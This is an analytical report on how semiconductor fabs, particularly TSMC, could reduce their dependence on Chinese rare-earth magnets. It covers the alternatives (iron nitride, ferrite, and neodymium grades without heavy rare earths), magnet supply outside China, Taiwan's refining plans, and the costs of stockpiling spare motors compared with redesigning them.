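Iron nitride is attractive because iron and nitrogen are abundant and the compound can in principle be very strongly magnetic. The best form, Fe₁₆N₂, has a saturation magnetisation (the maximum, with every atom magnetically aligned) of 2.8 T, according to *Data-driven high-throughput search for the accelerated discovery of rare-earth-free permanent magnets* (2025). According to the same paper, the properties of solid blocks remain largely unexplored because the pure material is hard to make, and a much-quoted figure for its resistance to demagnetisation came from thin films.

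Makers of neodymium magnets heat pressed powder to roughly 950–1,100°C to fuse it into a dense block. This method doesn't work for Fe₁₆N₂, which starts to decompose below 200°C, as Dirba, Gassmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Iron nitride Fe16N2*. They instead produced nanoparticles and pressed them together at low temperature.

Kesten, Brodatzki and Doppelbauer of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology simulated motors with iron nitride magnets in *Considerations on Iron Nitride Enabled Rare Earth Free Hybrid Variable Flux Machines*. A motor with a maximum torque of 25 N·m reached a peak efficiency of 96.4%, but one set of its magnets began to demagnetise above about 17 N·m, or 68% of the maximum. In a version that combined iron nitride with ferrite, the iron nitride had fully demagnetised by about 8 N·m, and the motor needed 60% more magnet material for the same output.

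The controller in these motors deliberately weakens and restores the magnets, so low coercivity is partly an advantage. One sharp acceleration could permanently weaken an ordinary servo motor with such magnets. The simulation also ignored temperature.

Kesten and colleagues call iron nitride an experimental technology that did not appear to be on sale. Niron is more optimistic. It showed prototype motors for vehicles and robots with the motor company Bimotal in January 2026, according to S&P Global's *CES 2026* (2026), and plans to open its first large factory in 2027. A fab-equipment maker designing a motor now would have much more reliable data on ferrite than on iron nitride.

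### Neodymium magnets without the heavy rare earths

A less drastic change is to keep the neodymium and remove the dysprosium and terbium, which would take the magnet off China's April 2025 list. Those two elements make up for the coercivity that neodymium magnets lose when hot. Coercivity here means the field that reverses the magnetisation itself, which is larger than the field that cancels the flux. An ordinary strong grade has a coercivity of about 950 kA/m at room temperature but only about 160 kA/m at 160°C, according to *Most frequently asked questions about the coercivity of Nd-Fe-B permanent magnets* (Li, Sepehri-Amin and colleagues, 2021), which gives the values in tesla (1 T is about 796 kA/m). Replacing 30% of the neodymium with dysprosium raises the room-temperature figure to about 2,400 kA/m.

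Dysprosium works because it ties the magnetisation more firmly to one direction in the crystal. The field needed to turn the magnetisation away from that direction is about twice as high in the dysprosium compound as in the neodymium one, and almost three times as high in the terbium compound, according to *Significant Progress for Hot-Deformed Nd-Fe-B Magnets*. Dysprosium also lowers the remanence, because its magnetic moments point opposite to those of the iron. To use less dysprosium and keep more remanence, many manufacturers now diffuse it into the finished magnet from the surface, so that it collects only in the outer shell of each grain, where reversal tends to start.

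Smaller grains can partly replace heavy rare earths by raising coercivity. When a grain's magnetisation reverses, its stray field helps to reverse its neighbours, and a smaller grain has a weaker effect. Li and colleagues describe a magnet with grains of about 1 micrometre that reached roughly 1,600 kA/m with no heavy rare earths. Fine neodymium-rich powder oxidises easily, and in ordinary processing coercivity falls again once the grains are smaller than about 3 micrometres, so the magnet's makers had to mill the powder in helium and sinter it in argon. Another method, adding a little gallium to help form non-magnetic layers between the grains, gave about 1,430 kA/m with grains as large as 5 micrometres.

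Hot deformation produces even finer grains. The manufacturer

1. melts the alloy and cools it very quickly on a spinning wheel, which leaves tiny crystals,
2. crushes the resulting ribbon and presses the powder into a block while hot, and
3. squeezes the hot block so that the grains flatten and their magnetic directions line up.

Squeezing at a higher temperature improves the alignment and so the remanence, but it also makes the grains grow, which lowers coercivity, as *High performance hot-deformed Nd-Fe-B magnets (Review)* describes. In experiments covered by *Development of High-Performance Hot-Deformed Neodymium–Iron–Boron Magnets without Heavy Rare-Earth Elements*, increasing neodymium from 12.7% to 14% of the atoms doubled coercivity from 720 to 1,430 kA/m.

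Daido Steel, the Japanese company that developed such magnets with Honda, has since improved them by diffusing an alloy of neodymium and copper into them. This thickens the layers between the grains, which weakens the magnetic links between grains. In Fujimura, Kajiwara and colleagues' *High performance HREE-free hot-deformed Nd-Fe-B magnets* (2025), the treatment raised coercivity at 150°C from 541 to 713 kA/m, while remanence at room temperature fell only from 1.42 to 1.40 T. Heat still weakens the magnets a lot. The coercivity of another of the team's samples fell by almost 60%, from 1,780 kA/m at room temperature to 729 kA/m at 150°C. The sample magnets were only 4 mm thick, and the diffused alloy was less concentrated at the centre than near the surface.

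Hybrid cars with hot-deformed magnets free of heavy rare earths went into mass production, according to *Development of Heavy-Rare-Earth-Free Hot-Deformed Nd-Fe-B Magnets*, an account from Japan's science ministry, MEXT. Proterial, another Japanese magnet maker, has reached 1.42 T and at least 1,830 kA/m in a sintered magnet without heavy rare earths. These were laboratory results, and the company planned to offer pre-production samples from April 2026, according to Magnetics Magazine's *Proterial Develops Heavy Rare Earth Free Neo Sintered Magnet for EV Motors*.

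An American supplier's catalogue gives a better idea of what an ordinary buyer can get. In Alliance's *Heavy Rare Earth Free NdFeB Magnets Not Requiring an Export License* (2025), the strongest grade for use up to 150°C that is reliably free of heavy rare earths has a remanence of 1.26–1.29 T. The best grade with heavy rare earths for that temperature has 1.45–1.48 T, so the same rotor would produce about 13% less torque without them. None of the grades for 180°C and above is free of heavy rare earths.

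Car motors need heat-resistant magnets. The magnets in a hybrid car run at about 450 K (177°C), according to *Micromagnetics of rare-earth efficient permanent magnets* (2019). Fab motors probably run much cooler, since cleanrooms stay close to 20°C and transport vehicles spend part of their time waiting. If so, many of them could do without heavy rare earths such as dysprosium, and some may already, because motor makers have no reason to pay for dysprosium they don't need. A supplier would still have to check that the opposing field from the motor's coils couldn't demagnetise the magnets during a hard stop or an electrical fault.

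Taiwan has begun exploring this option for other machines. In June 2026 its Metal Industries Research and Development Centre signed an agreement with Aichi Steel of Japan to assess dysprosium-free moulded magnets for the motors of robots and unmanned vehicles (王, 2026, *金屬中心攜手愛知製鋼簽署MOU*).

### Linear motors

*Motor Development for Electrical Drive Systems*, Binder's text for engineering students at Darmstadt, describes a linear motor as a rotary motor cut open and unrolled. The same physics applies, but the motor produces force instead of torque. Each square metre of facing surface produces B × A newtons, where B is the magnetic flux density and A is the current loading. At the same current loading, a motor with weaker magnets therefore has to be longer or wider to produce the same force.

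An overhead vehicle that weighs 100 kg with its load and accelerates at 2 m/s² (again, invented figures) needs 200 N of force. With a current loading of 20,000 A/m, the neodymium magnets in the earlier example would give about 20,000 N per square metre, so the vehicle needs about 100 cm² of active surface, or a square 10 cm on each side. With ferrite it needs about 315 cm², or a strip 10 cm wide and 32 cm long. A vehicle that carries a box of 300 mm wafers has room for that, though the extra coils and steel would add weight.

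In Muratec's *Overhead Hoist Transport G3X OHT*, the magnets lie along the track, where ferrite's low price would be a large advantage. If 10 km of track held 10 tonnes of neodymium magnets, they would cost $800,000 to $1 million at the prices Ghalavand and colleagues quote. The same volume of ferrite would weigh 6.7 tonnes and cost about $13,000 to $33,000. Muratec would have to design the track and vehicles together, so switching to ferrite would suit a new fab better than one already running.

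Hiwin's *High Performance Linear Motor White Paper* describes two main families, permanent-magnet motors and linear induction motors. With a linear induction motor, the track could be a plain strip of aluminium backed by steel, with no magnets. But the motor would be less efficient, and a vehicle that draws its power without contact has only a limited supply. Linear reluctance motors run along toothed steel and, like rotary reluctance motors, produce a pulsating force. A vehicle maker could also return to a rotary motor and drive wheels, but would lose the cleanliness that led Muratec to choose a linear motor.

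For precise work, many machines use an ironless linear motor, whose coils contain no steel. The magnets have no steel in the coils to pull on, so the motion is very smooth. But the whole thickness of the coil counts as air gap, which makes a strong magnet more important.

### Transport vehicles

Overhead vehicles are the most plausible place to remove rare earths completely. They have room for a larger motor and can tolerate some extra heat. Ferrite looks like the best candidate for the linear drive. The hoist is harder because its motor travels with the vehicle and has to lower a pod gently. A slow-turning spoke-type ferrite motor could probably drive it, with a brake to hold the load.

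No published test shows a motor without rare earths in a fab vehicle. The case for using one relies on the physics, the pump motor and the results from cars. A car motor has to survive more heat, but it does not run around the clock above a cleanroom, and tests of car motors do not cover particles. Stocker cranes and floor vehicles resemble ordinary industrial machinery, so the evidence from industrial drives applies better to them.

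### Wafer robots

A robot that works in air at a load port often has its motors in the base, where a larger motor might fit without adding weight to the arm. The robot's low speed and high torque also suit a ferrite spoke motor. The main risk is uneven torque, which could shake the wafer or make it slip. A controller can cancel much of the unevenness if the pattern is known, but the robot's maker would have to show this on the robot itself.

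Vacuum robots are harder because some have a wide air gap, which especially weakens flux concentration. If the gap in the earlier example grows from 1 mm to 3 mm, the flux density falls from 0.99 T to 0.70 T in the neodymium motor and from 0.66 T to 0.39 T in the ferrite spoke motor. The ferrite motor then needs 1.8 times the rotor volume of the neodymium motor, up from 1.5 times, in a chamber where space is scarce and heat escapes slowly.

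*Magnetically Suspended Linear Pulse Motor for Semiconductor Wafer Transfer in Vacuum Chamber* describes a 700 mm wafer-transfer arm that floated without contact and had teeth instead of a row of magnets. It shows that a toothed linear motor can carry an arm in a vacuum, though motors of this kind often have permanent magnets in the stationary part. For most vacuum robots, a neodymium magnet without heavy rare earths is a more realistic goal than a ferrite one.

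### Lithography stages

Replacing the rare-earth magnets in lithography stages is implausible with the alternatives now available. If a designer replaced neodymium magnets with ferrite ones of the same size, the coils would need about 3.1 times the current to produce the same force and would give off almost ten times the heat. Flux-concentrating iron could recover some of the field, but it would add weight to the moving part and bring back the cogging that ironless motors avoid. Motors without magnets also have problems with heat or uneven force, and a stage can tolerate little of either.

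Removing only the heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium, may be easier. Designers keep stages cool for accuracy, so the magnets hardly need dysprosium's heat resistance, and adding it would make them somewhat weaker. ASML may therefore already use magnets without dysprosium, though their composition is not public.

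## Whether enough magnets can be made outside China

If lithography stages have to keep their neodymium magnets, TSMC will depend on rare earths for years, even if it replaces every motor in its overhead vehicles. Its toolmakers would then want magnets that Beijing can't withhold, but few are available. According to the IEA, magnet factories outside China and Myanmar can meet only 14% of demand outside those two countries. Governments and companies are paying for more capacity, but the biggest planned increase is in mining, the stage where China's share is already smallest.

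### From ore to magnet

A sintered neodymium magnet goes through five main stages:

1. Mining. A hard-rock mine crushes its ore and concentrates the rare-earth minerals. At the clay deposits of southern China and Myanmar, which are rich in dysprosium and terbium, miners wash the elements out with a chemical solution.
2. Separation. A refinery dissolves the mixed rare earths in acid and divides them into pure oxides.
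3. Metal-making. A plant turns the oxide into metal, often by passing an electric current through a molten salt.
4. Alloying. A manufacturer melts the metal with iron and boron, casts the alloy into thin flakes and mills them into powder.
5. Sintering. The magnet maker presses the powder in a magnetic field so that the grains line up, heats it until it fuses, then cuts, coats and magnetises the block.

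China's share of refining, which includes separation, was 91% in 2024. By 2025, new American refineries and higher output in Malaysia had reduced it to 85%, according to Enlit, an energy-industry publication reporting on the IEA's work. The IEA gives no separate share for making metal and alloy, but calls this stage a critical bottleneck because few companies have the expertise. China's share of this stage is probably also around 90%, since Chinese factories make 94% of sintered magnets and need alloy for all of them.

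Separating rare earths takes many stages. At each stage, a refinery mixes the acid solution with an organic liquid that takes up one element slightly more readily than the next. If each stage multiplied the ratio of two elements by 1.5 (an invented figure), ten stages would multiply it by about 58, and twenty by more than 3,000. Heavy rare earths can need up to 40 times as many stages as light ones, so a refinery that separates them costs much more to build.

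### Why a Japanese or European magnet may depend on China

A German factory that wants to make magnets from Australian neodymium separated in Malaysia may have to buy Chinese metal or alloy instead if no plant outside China has spare capacity to turn the oxide into metal. Its dysprosium is even more likely to be Chinese. China and Myanmar together mined about 83% of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024, and Myanmar has long sent its raw material to China for refining. Dysprosium may be only 3% of the magnet's weight, but the factory can't make that grade without it, and exporting it from China requires a licence.

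New factories outside China may also depend on Chinese machines. In December 2023 China announced controls on rare-earth technology and equipment that cover nearly every stage of production, including alloy casting and the presses that align the powder. The IEA found that few companies elsewhere make this equipment and that buyers can wait several years for it. A magnet factory can therefore take years to start production after a government pays for it.

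### Taiwan's programme

On 24 October 2026, two days after the Reuters report on TSMC, Taiwanese media reported that the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) plans to refine rare earths. ITRI already has an experimental line. Its president, Chang Pei-zen, said it planned to build a demonstration plant in an industrial zone and aimed to produce 500 tonnes of oxides a year by the end of 2030, about half of Taiwan's demand. According to a summary of the coverage by the news aggregator Ripple, the economy ministry will help ITRI and manufacturers enlarge the line, but recovery costs and pollution control remain problems.

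The target of half is hard to reconcile with the government's other figures. If 500 tonnes is half of demand, Taiwan needs 1,000 tonnes a year. But early in 2026 the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, put consumption at 1,500 tonnes, rising to 2,000, according to Arab News. The plant would supply between a quarter and a third of that. TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Looks at Refining US Rare Earths Amid Supply Push* gives an earlier target of one-third by 2030, which experts thought would be difficult. Perhaps the planned tonnage has stayed the same and officials now define demand more narrowly.

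ITRI is concentrating on neodymium and dysprosium, according to Taiwan News, which is encouraging for motor makers. It plans to recycle its waste water and acid, which adds to the cost but should help with one of the main hazards of refining, waste water full of acids, solvents and metals. Refining projects outside the leading countries already cost about 50% more to run than those inside them, and between 20% and 150% more to build, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026). A small plant also spreads its fixed costs over less material. One Chinese refinery in Baotou can separate 106,661 tonnes of oxides a year, more than 200 times ITRI's target, according to Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand*.

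The plant will also need ore or scrap to refine. The officials assessing American deposits planned to visit Texas, Wyoming and California in the second half of 2026 to look at ore grades, according to Taipei Times.

Even if ITRI meets its target, it will have oxide, which must be turned into metal and then magnets before it can be used in a motor. Oxides of the magnet elements are about 86% metal by weight, and a neodymium magnet is a little under a third rare earth. So 500 tonnes of oxide would yield about 430 tonnes of metal, enough for at most 1,400 tonnes of magnets. That would be a large supply for fabs, but the published plan does not name a company to make the magnets. Only one or two Taiwanese companies refine or process rare earths, according to the business chamber's white paper reported by Taipei Times.

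The most likely candidates are the Japanese companies Shin-Etsu Chemical, TDK, Daido Steel and Proterial, which already make magnets or alloys. Taiwan might send rare-earth oxide to Japan and get it back in finished motors. This would suit fabs fairly well, since the leading makers of overhead vehicles are also Japanese, but it would not give Taiwan its own supply chain.

Taiwan's economy ministry is promoting six critical-minerals projects, including one for motors without heavy rare earths, according to a September 2026 report in the Taiwanese edition of The Epoch Times.

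The other is the Metal Industries Research and Development Centre's June 2026 agreement with Aichi Steel on dysprosium-free magnets for robots and unmanned vehicles. Aichi will contribute its experience of injection-moulding such magnets. 王 reports that a Taiwanese company, 喬智開發, will help choose the materials, and that the centre will work out how to build motors with the magnets and test the results. These are bonded magnets, the weaker kind. Wafer robots might be a reasonable later use, but the announcement does not mention fabs.

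### New plants in Japan, Australia, America and Europe

The Japanese project most relevant to chipmakers also concerns refining. Shin-Etsu plans to spend at least ¥35 billion on a new plant in Fukui prefecture, where it already has two refining sites, and the Japanese government will pay ¥17.5 billion of that, according to a June 2026 report by the Taiwanese site TechNews, which cites Nikkei. Wang's *Shin-Etsu plans rare earth plant in Japan to counter China supply curbs* (2026) says the aim is to reduce dependence on China for materials used in electric vehicles and chipmaking equipment. Shin-Etsu makes magnets itself, so it could use the output without waiting for another company to build the next stage.

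The IEA's list of projects outside China, compiled in early 2026, shows how much more refining than magnet-making companies have planned. This is a selection:

| Company and site | Stage | Planned annual output by 2035 (tonnes) | Status in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynas, Malaysia | Separation | 17,200 more than today | Operating |
| Arafura, Australia | Mining and separation | 17,000 | Planned |
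| Iluka, Australia | Separation | 13,500 | Planned |
| MP Materials, California | Separation | 5,250 more than today | Operating |
| Solvay, France | Separation | 2,000 more than today | Operating |
| USA Rare Earth, France | Metal and alloy | 2,650 | Planned |
| Vulcan Elements, United States | Magnets | 7,000 | Planned |
| Noveon, Texas | Magnets | 5,600 more than today | Operating |
| MP Materials, "10X", United States | Magnets | 4,900 | Planned |
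| Neo, Estonia | Magnets | 2,800 more than today | Opened in 2025 |
| MP Materials, Texas | Magnets | 2,100 | Opened in 2025 |

The separation figures include cerium, lanthanum and other elements that magnet makers don't need. The IEA labels the magnet figures as rare-earth content, but they are more likely tonnes of finished magnets and alloy, because its full list adds up to 36,100 tonnes, twice the total it gives for rare-earth content.

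Planned capacity is also much less certain than operating capacity. REalloys, an American company, signed preliminary terms on 3 November 2026 to lease land at an army depot in Utah for a plant that would refine dysprosium and terbium. It expects to be able to produce neodymium and praseodymium metal in Canada early in 2027, and hopes to make its first American magnets by 2030. According to 吳's *美軍基地擬建重稀土加工廠 鎖定國防磁鐵拚2030量產* (2026), the company had $106.4 million in unrestricted cash in mid-November and quarterly revenue of about $400,000. It had already committed about $56 million to the Canadian project.

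India has a similar timetable. NAN GreenMet plans to invest $130 million in what it calls the country's first fully integrated magnet plant and to start commercial production there in early 2028 (Hsiao, *NAN GreenMet to invest US$130M in India's first integrated rare earth magnet plant*, 2026).

### Recycling

Old magnets are an attractive source because they already contain useful amounts of dysprosium. But about three-quarters of the rare earths that recyclers recover come from factory scrap, mostly in China, where most magnets are made. Recyclers elsewhere have to collect old products and take them apart. David Merriman of the consultancy Project Blue described their capacity as "minuscule" beside China's (S&P Global, April 2026).

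The largest supply deal of this kind outside China is Apple's $500 million agreement with MP Materials, signed in July 2025, according to Chris Berry, an adviser quoted in the same report. Berry said MP would have to collect a very large number of hard drives and earphones to make a profit. Another American company, ReElement, is planning a 3,000-tonne processing plant with South Korea's POSCO International and hopes to reach full capacity in the second half of 2027. ReElement says it can match the cheaper Chinese refiners by separating the elements with chromatography instead of solvents. If it can do so at full scale, its method would be important well beyond recycling.

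For heavy rare earths, the most important project is Caremag's plant in south-western France. It is meant to recycle 2,000 tonnes of magnets and refine 5,000 tonnes of mining concentrate a year, producing 600 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium oxides, or about 15% of world output, according to TrendForce. If the two elements make up 3% of a magnet's weight, that would be enough for roughly 17,000 tonnes of magnets. Japanese backers have put in €110 million and the French government €106 million. The plant was not yet supplying oxides when Wang's *Japan, France push to secure rare-earth supply beyond China* (2026) described it in June.

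Recycling will grow slowly as electric cars and wind turbines wear out. The IEA expects old car motors outside China to contain about 4,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year by 2040. By 2050, recycling old products could reduce the world's need for mining by about 10%, and recycling factory scrap could reduce it by another 25%.

### Niron's iron-nitride plants

Niron Magnetics makes its magnets from iron nitride, so it doesn't depend on the rare-earth supply chain. Its first large plant, in Sartell, Minnesota, should start production in 2027 with a capacity of 1,500 tonnes a year. In November 2026 the company announced a second plant, in Dothan, Alabama, which would cost $1.8 billion and make 10,000 tonnes a year, according to 商傳媒's *美新創斥資18億美元建廠 量產無稀土永久磁鐵攻電動車* (2026). The report gives no opening date for the Alabama plant.

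Together the plants would produce 11,500 tonnes, more than any single magnet project on the IEA's list. But iron nitride magnets are weaker than neodymium magnets, so they can't replace them tonne for tonne. Honda invested in Niron in September, and carmakers could take much of the early output. If the Minnesota plant opens on time, a maker of fab equipment could get samples in 2027 at the earliest, and would still have to design a motor around them and get it qualified.

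### Planned output beside what fabs need

The world used about 90,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths in 2024, counting only the weight of the elements, and the IEA expects it to use more than 120,000 in 2030. Demand outside China should rise from about 40,000 tonnes now to about 60,000 in 2035. By then, if every announced project succeeds, plants outside China would make 57,000 tonnes of magnets and alloy. These would contain 18,000 tonnes of rare earths, about 30% of what those regions need. That share may be too high, because the total combines metals, alloys and finished magnets and would count some material twice if one company's alloy goes into another's magnets.

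China exported 57,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in 2025. At best, factories outside China would make about that much in 2035, when demand will have grown by half. Mining is less of a constraint, because planned mines outside China would produce more than 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths in 2035, nearly three times what the planned magnet factories could use.

Fabs need only a tiny part of the available supply, even with the shortage of tens of thousands of tonnes that matters to the car industry. The hypothetical fab with 200 overhead vehicles needed eight spare motors a year. If each contains half a kilogram of magnets, they would contain 4 kg in total, about as much as one or two electric-car motors. A new fab would need far more, with 10 tonnes of magnets along its track and perhaps another 10 tonnes in its other machines. Ten such fabs a year would need 200 tonnes, or about 0.35%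 of the output planned for 2035.

### Whether chipmakers can outbid other buyers

TSMC's suppliers might be able to outbid all other magnet buyers, because magnets are a trivial part of the cost of their machines. The $50,000 overhead vehicle in the earlier example contains 1 kg of neodymium magnets, which cost $80–100. If the price rose tenfold, the vehicle would cost $720–900 more, an increase of less than 2%. A fab waiting for vehicles would quickly lose more than that.

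Carmakers would also pay a great deal for magnets if their production lines were about to stop. Rare earths account for less than 1% of a car's value, and the IEA estimates that tripling their price would raise the cost of a car by 0.1%. Chipmakers can probably afford to bid higher, but they can't expect other buyers to drop out early.

A fab's suppliers would do better to buy before a shortage. American customers won't buy domestic rare earths because they cost three times as much, according to Neal Dingmann, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair quoted by S&P Global. A buyer willing to pay triple therefore has little competition while Chinese magnets are available, and new magnet makers are eager for long-term customers because their lenders ask for them. A fab's suppliers buy too few magnets to finance a new factory, but an existing factory could easily fit in their orders.

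TSMC would have to arrange this indirectly, because it doesn't buy the magnets. A motor maker buys them and sells its motors to the company that builds the vehicle. The motor maker will pay ten times the usual price only if it knows that a company further down the supply chain will reimburse it. TSMC could promise this, but it would first have to find out who makes the motors and where their magnets come from.

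Offering more money also helps less when the output is already promised to someone. The US Army would have the first right to buy what REalloys refines in Utah, though it wouldn't have to buy any. The carmaker Stellantis has reportedly committed to buy from Caremag. Small customers risk being turned away, as happened in the yttrium shortage, and a maker of wafer-handling motors would be a small customer almost anywhere.

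Specialised grades are harder to buy than ordinary ones. Patents cover much of the process for diffusing dysprosium into a finished magnet, and only one company outside China supplies the equipment. That equipment reportedly costs more than ten times as much as it does in China and takes longer to arrive. A buyer can pay more to have its order filled first at a factory that has the equipment, but this won't quickly get another factory equipped. If only two or three factories make the grade a motor needs, total world magnet production is a poor guide to whether the motor's manufacturer can get the magnets.

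Higher prices do little to increase the supply of heavy rare earths, at least in the short run. A mine produces all its rare earths together, in proportions that depend on the deposit, so it can't extract only dysprosium when dysprosium becomes expensive. DIGITIMES reported that by July 2026 companies outside China had used up stocks meant to last 6 to 12 months, and that Western prices were still rising while Chinese prices held steady.

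If dysprosium makes up 3% of the magnets' weight, the hypothetical fab would need 120 g a year for its spare motors and 300 kg for the 10 tonnes of magnets in its track. Someone outside China will nearly always have that much to sell, so "scarce at any price" would still be an exaggeration for a buyer this small. It is harder to have a suitably equipped factory make the dysprosium into the right magnets before the fab needs the motors.

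Motors that run cool enough to do without heavy rare earths avoid much of this difficulty. Other industries are also moving away from heavy rare earths. A major magnet buyer has removed them from its specification, according to MP Materials' chief executive, James Litinsky, quoted by S&P Global. If more buyers follow, the available dysprosium will meet more of the remaining demand, and a supplier of fab motors will have more magnet factories to choose from.

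## Replacing motors or stockpiling them

Fabs need so few magnets for repairs that TSMC could buy several years' worth of spare motors and leave its machines as they are. A new kind of motor costs money to design, and a fab has to test it before using it in production. But the spares would eventually run out, and TSMC would still have to buy complete machines for new fabs.

### What a fab has to check

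A replacement motor has to fit the old one's space, mountings and wiring. The ferrite motor in the earlier comparison needed about 1.5 times the rotor volume of a neodymium motor, so a vehicle maker might have to rebuild the frame around it.

In an overhead vehicle, the extra weight hangs from the ceiling. Engineers have to check the rails and their supports, especially where vehicles queue, and they also have to check the brakes. Vehicles travel at about 5 metres per second, according to Kim, in *OHT Moving Wafers Along Ceiling Rails*. If a vehicle slows at 2 m/s², it stops in

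v² ÷ 2a = 5² ÷ (2 × 2) ≈ 6.3 m

If a vehicle is 10% heavier but has the same braking force, it needs about 6.9 m to stop. The traffic-control software must then leave a longer gap between vehicles, which can slow the whole fleet. Gu and colleagues advise validation at each facility even for a routing software change that doesn't alter the vehicles or their safety controls.

The Elec, a South Korean trade publication, reports that vehicle makers compete on speed, low noise and low dust. A hotter motor may give off more vapour from its insulation, and an ordinary cooling fan would blow particles around a cleanroom. Uneven torque can shake the wafers and wear the hoist's belts. A fab would therefore want to measure particles and vibration while the vehicle carries real loads, and to retune the motor's drive electronics.

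Reliability takes the longest to show. If a group of motors runs without a failure, a common statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the annual failure rate is below 3 divided by the number of motor-years tested. A supplier would need about 43 motor-years without a failure to show that the rate is below 7%, which 100 motors would accumulate in just over five months. Showing that it is below 2% would take the same motors 18 months. Engineers can shorten the test with heat and heavy loads, but then they have to argue that the harsher test resembles normal use.

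The hoist also needs a new safety assessment, because it lifts a heavy box above people and expensive machines. Buyers commonly ask for an assessment against S2, a safety guideline from the industry association SEMI.

There is no public figure for how long a fab takes to qualify a vehicle motor. The South Korean company SFA introduced a new vehicle in stages, first using it in part of its customers' operations and then testing it on mass-production lines, according to ETNews' *Responding to the market where Japan is leading… Developing next generation OHT*. A new motor would probably follow a similar path. Judging from those steps, qualification seems more likely to take a year or two than several months.

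### Running fabs and new ones

Refitting a running fab makes little sense unless the new motor is a direct replacement. The old motors still work, so the fab would spend money and risk stoppages to remove magnets it already owns. For a while it would also have two kinds of vehicle on one track, and the heavier kind might slow down the lighter.

Refitting would be even harder with a linear motor like Muratec's, whose magnets lie along the track. Intel's D1 site in Oregon has more than 27 miles (43 km) of track. A fab could not easily replace that much track while its vehicles were delivering wafers.

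In a new fab, the supplier can design the rail, vehicle and software together and test the fleet before production starts. But a new fab has no working system to fall back on, so a bad motor could delay the opening. New fabs are still the better place to begin, and a running fab could adopt the motor later as its old vehicles wear out.

### The cost of five years of spare motors

The earlier examples used a fleet of 200 vehicles, but the largest sites have far more. Intel has 1,700 at D1, and Samsung has about 1,850 at its first Pyeongtaek fab, according to Kim. TSMC's figure is not public. Evertiq's *Inside Fab 21* (2026) mentions about 700 pods, not vehicles, at TSMC's Arizona site.

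This illustration combines Samsung's fleet with several assumptions:

- Each vehicle has two motors with 0.5 kg of magnets each, or 1 kg per vehicle. This is probably generous, because Buchert (2013), in *Analysis of rare earths*, gives 0.05–0.2 kg as typical for an industrial servo motor, although some contain several kilograms.
- About 7.1% of the motors fail each year, the average for general industry in studies from the 1980s cited by Efficient Plant, a maintenance magazine.
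- The fab replaces every failed motor with a new one, at an invented price of $1,000.

The fab then needs

1,850 × 2 × 0.0708 × 5 ≈ 1,310 motors

over five years. They contain about 0.65 tonnes of magnets and cost $1.3 million. The magnets alone would cost only $52,000–66,000 at the prices used earlier, but a fab with a broken hoist needs a finished motor.

The failure rate is the weakest assumption, because the studies behind it are old and cover ordinary industrial motors, whereas a hoist motor starts and stops all day. Reliamag's *Electric Motor Failure Statistics* summarises power-station data in which annual failure rates range from about 0.9% in the most reliable group of generating units to 9.5% in the least reliable.

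| Annual failure rate | Motors for five years | Magnets (tonnes) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 167 | 0.08 | $0.17 million |
| 7.1% | 1,310 | 0.65 | $1.3 million |
| 9.5% | 1,758 | 0.88 | $1.8 million |
| Every motor fails once | 3,700 | 1.85 | $3.7 million |

The price of a motor is also a guess, but it should be no higher than the price of a whole vehicle. Kim reports that a vehicle costs about 40 million won, or $29,000 at 1,400 won to the dollar. Even if the fab bought a complete vehicle for each of the 1,310 failures, it would pay about $37 million.

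A day without production would cost more than that. TSMC (2025) reported revenue of NT$335.77 billion for August 2025, which is about NT$10.8 billion a day, or $350 million at 31 Taiwan dollars to the US dollar. TSMC runs six very large fabs with a combined capacity of more than 13 million wafers a year. If each earned a sixth of the company's revenue, it would bring in about $58 million a day. That estimate is somewhat high for an average large fab, because TSMC also has smaller fabs, and low for one that makes the most expensive chips.

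By this measure, the stock of 1,310 motors costs as much as the fab earns in about half an hour. Stocking a complete vehicle for every failure would cost about 15 hours' revenue. A fab that loses a day's output may recover some or all of the revenue by catching up later, but that is hard at present because TSMC cannot meet demand even while it expands. A few missing vehicles would not stop a whole fab, so the cost of the stock should be weighed against the chance of a stoppage. At $1.3 million, the motors would be worth buying if they had a better than 2% chance of saving one day's output.

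### The case for storing finished motors

The true cost of the stock is lower still, because the fab would have bought most of these motors anyway, only later. If the stock falls steadily from $1.3 million to nothing over five years and financing costs 8% a year, the fab would pay about $260,000 in financing, plus the cost of storage and any unused motors. A vehicle maker could easily spend more than that on testing a new design.

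The fab may not need new magnets for every repair. Buchert found that industrial motors last about 15 years and that rotors with magnets seldom need repair, and listed reusing old rotors as one way to save rare earths. If a bearing or winding fails, a workshop can often replace it and put the old rotor back. The fab would not need a Chinese export licence for magnets it already owns, but it would need a repairer that can keep the motor clean and rebalance it.

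Stockpiling can also begin immediately. A spare motor bought in Japan does not currently need a Chinese licence, but it might if the October 2025 controls resumed, so chipmakers that want spares have good reason to order them soon.

There is a strong case for stockpiling motors to keep existing transport vehicles running. On these numbers, TSMC would have trouble justifying a redesign by the need for spare parts alone.

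### Where a stock falls short

Five years of spares would last longer than the one to two years of rare-earth supplies that Cliff Hou mentioned in 2025, but if magnets were still unavailable in the sixth year, the fab would face the same problem with older machines. Magnets keep well in storage, but the grease in a motor's bearings ages, and its position sensor may be incompatible with newer electronics.

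Stockpiling motors for new fabs would be harder. TSMC is building 25 fabs and advanced packaging plants in 2026, compared with five or six in the past, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026). One new fab with 1,850 vehicles would need 3,700 motors, almost three times the five-year stock. TSMC could afford to store those too, at $3.7 million on the same assumptions. But it would have to choose the motors before the vehicle maker had settled the design, and the maker would have to agree to build vehicles around motors supplied by TSMC. It would be more practical for the vehicle maker to hold the stock and for TSMC to promise to buy it.

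The motors also have to match the machines. Hoists, stocker cranes, load ports and robots use different models, and a spare for one is usually useless in another. Dividing the stock makes it less efficient. If failures are random, a fab that wants a 99% chance of not running out needs to add roughly

2.33 × √(expected failures)

to the expected number for each model. With 1,310 expected failures of a single model, that is 84 more motors, or 6%. If 20 models share the failures equally, each needs 19 more on top of an expected 65 or 66, so the total rises by 29%. Real failures also tend to cluster. In the power-station data, half of the failed motors were on 17% of the generating units, and a fab with a bad batch of hoists could use up that model's spares quickly.

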